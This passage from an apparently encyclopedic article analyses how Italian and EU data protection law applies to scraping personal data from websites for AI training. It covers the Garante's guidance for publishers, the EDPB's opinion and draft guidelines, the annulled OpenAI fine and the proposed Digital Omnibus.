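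It is less clear whether the council may use a robots.txt rule to block only AI training crawlers, since the ban on filters concerns search engines. However, the law also provides for the reuse of this information, within the limits of data protection law, which weakens the argument that training is incompatible with publication. Blocking would also achieve little, because councils now send much of their contract data to a national database run by ANAC, the anti-corruption authority. The council would do better to leave these pages open, limit excessive traffic, publish no more than the law requires and remove the data when the publication period ends.

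The staff page is different because no transparency rule requires the council to publish a photograph of a parking permit clerk. Before considering any technical measure, the council should ask whether it needs the photographs on the page at all. Residents can manage with an office, a name and a phone number, and colleagues can see the pictures on the internal network. If the council has a good reason to keep some photographs public, it can exclude the page in robots.txt and briefly record why it chose not to do more.

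Removing unnecessary data is the only step that works against every bot. It follows from data minimisation, although it is not among the Garante's four measures. It also addresses a more immediate legal risk. The Garante's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026) reports that complaints about staff data on public bodies' websites remain numerous. The Garante fined several councils, including one that had published employees' individual performance scores and another that had revealed an employee's degree of disability. Search engines had indexed many of the pages that people complained about.

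### Reception and the question of burden

Most published reactions were descriptive and fairly favourable. DLA Piper regarded the guidance as preliminary, pending the Garante's decisions in its ongoing investigations. QuotidianoPiù (2024), an Italian professional news service, read it as an attempt to draw attention to indiscriminate data collection and encourage countermeasures. The Polish data protection authority (UODO) passed on the Garante's advice in *Sztuczna inteligencja*. Balboni and colleagues pointed out that several of the measures also appear in other areas of EU law. For example, copyright law lets rightholders opt their works out of text and data mining, and the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI under the AI Act referred to robots.txt.

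A serious objection to the whole approach, however, is that it shifts work from those who profit from scraping to those harmed by it. Thousands of schools, clubs and small businesses have to learn about crawlers, update lists of crawler names and pay for protection because of how a few AI companies choose to collect data. The people whose data is on these sites benefit only if each operator does this competently.

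The Garante responds in the note that the measures are optional and that none can prevent scraping completely. This response is less convincing on the practical burden, because organisations need time to assess the measures properly even if they decide against them. A standard form for small organisations, or a maintained list of AI crawlers, would have reduced the work considerably.

The Garante has also described the note in stronger terms. In its *Relazione sull'attività 2023* (2024), a press summary from July 2024, it claimed to have set "the rules" for defending data against scraping.

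### The Garante's work on scraping since the note

In November 2024 the Garante warned the newspaper group Gedi about an agreement to provide its archives to OpenAI for training, according to Balboni and colleagues. Gedi would have to comply with the GDPR, including people's right to object, when disclosing any personal data in the archives. A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers to protect the people in its articles can expect similar scrutiny if it later sells those articles to an AI company.

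That month the Garante also decided its case against OpenAI over ChatGPT, which ended in a €15 million fine, its best-known penalty against a developer of generative AI. The Court of Rome upheld the appeal in a judgment published on 18 March 2026, so the fine is annulled, at least for now. The Garante has temporarily removed the decision from its website, leaving only a notice at *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Madau's *Intelligenza artificiale e protezione dei dati personali nella p.a* (2026) lists the annulled decision as the ChatGPT case.

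In its *Relazione sull'attività 2025* of 2 July 2026, the Garante singled out its preventive work against the use of scraped data in AI training as particularly important, but gave no details. The AI sections of its full annual report describe no action against a website for failing to keep scrapers out. The closest examples concern two social networks that planned to train AI on their own users' data. The Garante examined the plans with other European authorities, checked whether one network's objection forms worked, and published instructions for opting out.

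## What the European Board asks of those who scrape

The Garante's scraping note left open whether an AI developer may lawfully copy personal data from public web pages. The EDPB has addressed that question in two texts. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered questions from the Irish data protection authority about AI models. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) are still a draft, which the Board adopted on 7 July 2026 and opened for comment until 30 October.

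In both texts the Board accepted that a private developer may be able to rely on legitimate interest. It considered consent impractical, because a developer has no contact with the millions of people whose data it collects. To rely on legitimate interest, the developer has to pass the three-step test in Article 6(1)(f) GDPR and record its reasoning.

### The three steps

A company in Turin that wants to train a chatbot on Italian web pages must first name an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real. Most developers should be able to do this easily. The Board gave developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of an interest that can qualify. If the company is building a general-purpose model and has not decided how people will use it, the Board recommends stating the purpose of the development, for example commercial or scientific.

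The second step is necessity. The company has to show that the data will serve its purpose and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. The Board wrote in the opinion that using personal data is unnecessary if a developer can achieve its purpose with a model that involves none. For example, a developer building a chatbot that only answers questions about cooking does not need data from a patients' forum.

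Necessity is harder to judge for a general-purpose model, since its developer can argue that almost any text improves it. The Board acknowledged in the draft that data minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data. An authority could still ask whether the developer tried replacing names and email addresses with invented ones. In the opinion, the Board suggested this for language models, where the real names often don't matter.

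The third step is to weigh the company's interest against the rights of the people whose data it collects. The Board listed several risks to them, including loss of control over their data, self-censorship by people who feel watched, and deepfakes. It also noted that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Data about children, finances or location weigh more heavily, as does indiscriminate collection.

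Safeguards can tip the balance in the company's favour. The company could, for example, let people object before collection starts, or wait a reasonable period between collecting the data and training on them. But a safeguard counts only if it goes beyond what the GDPR requires. The right to object under Article 21 applies whenever a controller relies on legitimate interest, so respecting it does not count as an additional safeguard.

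### The Board's examples

In Example 4 of the draft, someone uploads their data to an open platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen. The Board concluded that this person can reasonably expect third parties to scrape the data for AI. This helps the Turin company, but expectations are only one factor in the balancing test. If the person's posts also describe a friend's divorce, the friend may not have known the information was online.

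In Example 5, the platform instead uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states on its site that it does not allow AI developers to use its users' data. Its users therefore cannot reasonably expect their data to be scraped for that purpose. It is hard to see what the scraping company could cite to outweigh those expectations, though the Board did not write that scraping such a platform is always unlawful.

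Example 7 is the only one in which the Board accepted that a developer would generally pass the balancing test. The developer is building a text generator and uses only open sources where the people concerned have manifestly made the content public. It uses only material that is in the public domain or whose rightholders have not opted out of text and data mining. It also limits memorisation and problematic outputs, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources in a public privacy policy.

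This dataset is much narrower than what an ordinary crawl would produce. An ordinary crawl would also include a newspaper's report of a trial, with personal data that the defendant did not publish, and a parking permit clerk's photograph that the council put online. The Turin company could follow Example 7 if it trained on personal blogs. If it also wanted news archives and public bodies' websites, it would have to argue the balance of interests without an example to rely on.

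### Collecting less and informing people

Data minimisation applies whatever the result of the balancing test. Before collecting anything, the company should consider synthetic data, set precise criteria and map what it expects to find. It should filter out unnecessary categories of data, such as bank transactions, and avoid websites that are used mainly by minors or that use technical measures to clearly oppose scraping. During collection, it can use filters that recognise the format of a phone number or social security number. Afterwards, it should anonymise or pseudonymise the data where feasible.

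The company must also tell people that it has their data. Article 14(5)(b) GDPR makes an exception where informing each person is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the Board warned commercial developers not to rely on it routinely. The company has to weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not knowing, taking into account how many people there are, how old the data are and what safeguards exist.

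The Board illustrated the limits with two examples. A developer that collects posts going back 20 years, without direct identifiers, from perhaps millions of people need not contact them individually. A developer that collects recent discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, must contact each of them. The second example is slightly odd, because elsewhere in the draft the Board suggests excluding data behind a login as a safeguard, and it should not be read as permission to scrape closed groups.

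Even when the exception applies, the developer must publish the information, including the characteristics of its crawler and a list of sources that is as complete as possible, with an explanation of what is missing. The Board considers it good practice to provide a searchable list of web addresses. A council could then check whether the developer had copied its staff page. At present it can check only by studying its own server logs, and it cannot check at all if the developer got the copy from someone else's archive.

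### Sensitive data and the search-engine case

A large crawl will almost certainly collect some special categories of data, such as a blogger's account of her depression or a union's list of delegates. Legitimate interest alone does not permit processing these data, and no exception in Article 9 GDPR obviously covers everything a crawler might collect.

The Board looked for a solution in *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on people who wanted Google to remove links from the results for their names. The Court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines too, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google had to examine a link when the person asked for its removal, rather than check every page before indexing it.

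A developer may be able to use the same reasoning if four conditions hold. The processing must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways. The developer must collect the sensitive data only incidentally, despite measures to avoid them. It must be difficult or impossible to tell in advance which data are sensitive. And the developer must take measures within its powers to stop the data from spreading. At a minimum, it must apply filters before collection, delete sensitive data as soon as it identifies them, use testing and output filters during development, and continue monitoring once the model is in use.

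The comparison with search engines is weakest on the first condition. A search engine can easily remove its link to a page that still exists elsewhere, but a model absorbs the text during training, and the Board wrote that removing it afterwards is difficult. An output filter can stop the chatbot from repeating the blogger's diagnosis, but the information may remain in the model. The Board left it to each developer to show that the comparison holds and stressed that the judgment is not a general exemption.

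### How the draft fits the Garante's note

The Garante made technical measures against scraping optional for the publisher, and the Board wants the developer to respect them once they are in place.

| On the website | Garante's note, for publishers | EDPB's draft, for developers |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt or CAPTCHA | Optional | Exclude the site (paragraph 37); users who know of the measure are less likely to expect scraping (paragraph 64) |
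| Login | Optional, but unsuitable for information meant to be public | Exclude the site (paragraph 37); avoiding data behind a login is also a possible safeguard (paragraph 66) |
| Ban in the terms of service | Optional | Not mentioned in paragraph 37, which concerns technical measures; an express ban on AI use counts in Example 5 |
| No barrier | Not a breach in itself | Not consent to scraping (paragraph 45) |

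The Board has become stricter about robots.txt since its December 2024 opinion, in which it listed respect for the file among measures that "may prove useful" to reduce the risks of scraping. In the draft guidelines, it moved this to the section on data minimisation, which is a legal duty. A developer would therefore find it harder to present obeying robots.txt as an extra safeguard, and would have to explain why it needed any pages it scraped despite the file. The Board still uses the word "should", and the guidelines will not be binding even when final.

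Paragraph 37 makes a robots.txt rule more useful to publishers than it was when the Garante wrote its note, because they can now cite the rule in a complaint. It also addresses part of the objection that the Garante shifted the work onto the victims of scraping, although publishers still have to act before the paragraph helps them.

The Board did not explain what counts as clear opposition when a site blocks only some crawlers. If the council's robots.txt file names only GPTBot, Google-Extended and CCBot, the Turin company could argue that its own crawler is still allowed. A rule against all bots would remove the doubt but could also block search engines. A sensible compromise is to name the known AI crawlers in the file and state on the site that nobody may use its personal data to train AI. The statement also helps with paragraph 64, since hardly any visitors open a robots.txt file.

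The draft does not replace the Garante's advice, because it does not cover whether publishers should block scrapers. It also excludes organisations that train AI on data they already hold, such as a social network using its members' posts; public bodies that scrape, such as a public university building an Italian language model; and data brokers that collect datasets for others without training AI themselves. The GDPR still applies to all of them. A developer that buys a broker's dataset is covered by the draft and needs its own legal basis for using it.

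### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

If the Turin company fails the test but trains its model anyway, the consequences depend partly on what the model retains. The Board's opinion lists measures an authority can take against the developer, from a fine to an order to erase part of the dataset. If these are not enough, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided that this is proportionate.

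The Board then distinguished three situations. In the first, the model still contains personal data and the company that trained it unlawfully also puts it into use. The authority must then decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the use unlawful too. If the company also relies on legitimate interest for the use, the earlier breach counts against it when its interests are weighed against those of the people whose data it uses.

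Any other organisation that uses the model has to make its own checks. A hospital that licenses the chatbot should ask where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The higher the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the checks should be. The declaration of conformity that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems can help, but it does not prove compliance with the GDPR.

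The outcome is different if the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. If using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation and the unlawful training does not affect it, though the authority can still penalise the original training. This gives developers a strong reason to claim anonymity, so the Board set a high threshold. The likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining them through queries, must be insignificant.

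Italian law may be stricter. In a footnote, the Board pointed to Article 2-decies of the Privacy Code, which bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules. The Board did not say how this would apply to a model.

### What the Garante has decided about scraping

The Garante's earlier decisions concerned products that identified individual people. In February 2022 it fined Clearview AI €20 million for building a facial recognition database from photographs on the web. It found that Clearview had no adequate legal basis, rejecting legitimate interest as one, and ordered the company to delete the data of people in Italy. In May 2023 it fined the operator of Trovanumeri €60,000 and prohibited its scraped phone directory, because Italian law requires general directories to draw on the telephone operators' shared database.

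Neither decision settles the question of scraping for generative AI. Clearview sold the ability to identify a stranger from a photograph, and Trovanumeri published people's names with their phone numbers. The Turin company, by contrast, wants to train its chatbot in Italian, and it can try to prevent the chatbot from revealing anything about individuals. Both decisions confirm, however, that personal data on a public web page remain protected, which is also the Board's starting point.

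The OpenAI decision of 2 November 2024 dealt more directly with the issue. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the case to press reports of a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. The breaches concerned the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks, a data breach that OpenAI had not reported to the Garante, and an earlier information campaign that it had not carried out as ordered. Along with the €15 million fine, the Garante ordered a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

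According to the summary in the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante held that OpenAI had not proved that it had identified a legal basis before it started processing personal data to train ChatGPT. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported a broader finding, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The failure the Garante found was one of accountability, and its finding leaves open whether a developer that completes its assessment before processing starts can rely on legitimate interest.

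The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026 because the Garante was no longer the competent authority. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country of a company's main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings and almost nine months before the Garante issued its decision.

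The Garante had argued that it kept its power over breaches that were complete by that date, and it had sent Ireland the files on those that were continuing. The court rejected this distinction, relying heavily on the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, under which a pending case can still move to the new lead authority until a final decision is adopted. The opinion is not binding, but the court called it an authoritative guide as well as soft law, and it helped to undo the Garante's best-known AI decision. The court did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds, including the one on legal basis. No further appeal to the Court of Cassation has been publicly reported.

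*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique on the European Law Blog, disputes the court's reasoning. It questions whether the Irish authority can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, and if the Irish authority cannot, no other authority could. The critique also warns that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company under investigation by a dozen European authorities, could end all those cases by opening an office in the EU. The concern seems justified for completed breaches, although the new lead authority would still handle continuing ones.

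The annulment left little case law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the OpenAI decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe concerning generative AI's launch period. But authorities have changed companies' behaviour without fining them. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause training AI on its European users' public posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, better objection forms and technical safeguards.

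### Reactions to the draft

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, urged the Board on 30 October 2026 to state more firmly when scraping for AI training is illegal, which in EPIC's view is "nearly always". It also objected to the draft's exclusion of data brokers, who often build huge datasets for several kinds of customer. This second criticism is persuasive, because the draft gives brokers no guidance on the choices they should make before collecting data, and a developer that buys the finished dataset cannot make those choices afterwards.

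Scraping companies have the opposite complaint. In Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, its chief legal officer, Sally-Anne Hinfey, argued that turning robots.txt, a rudimentary 30-year-old standard, into a legal barrier would disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. Zyte has an interest because it sells scraping services. But a website's operator writes the robots.txt file, and its wishes may differ from those of the people whose data are on the site. A large platform could also block competitors' crawlers and train on its users' posts itself, which the draft does not cover.

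Some of these duties are easier to meet at scale than others. A crawler can check robots.txt automatically and record every address it visits, so excluding sites and publishing a list of sources should be manageable. Recognising every mention of someone's illness in billions of sentences is much harder, as is judging whether the people described made that information public themselves. The Board admitted in the draft that several of the requirements are challenging, but insisted that developers must still be able to show compliance.

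Developers that work in both the EU and the UK also have to follow the British regulator, which published its own expectations on 8 October 2026. Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that these expectations broadly match the Board's but differ on documentation and special categories of data.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

The law may change before the Board finishes its scraping guidelines. Its guidelines on the Digital Services Act, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), took a year to go from draft to final text, according to their version history. At the same pace, the scraping guidelines would be ready in about July 2027.

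The EU is negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), their text would add an article to the GDPR allowing developers to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. This would confirm the legal basis that many developers already assume is available. Because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), developers would apparently still have to show necessity and weigh the interests involved.

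The privacy group noyb sees the change as far more drastic. Its *AI* (2026) accused the member states of approving the "digital expropriation" of Europeans and creating massive loopholes for AI companies. The text is not yet law, so the Turin company still has to pass the current test. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in early October that the camps in the Parliament were still far apart.
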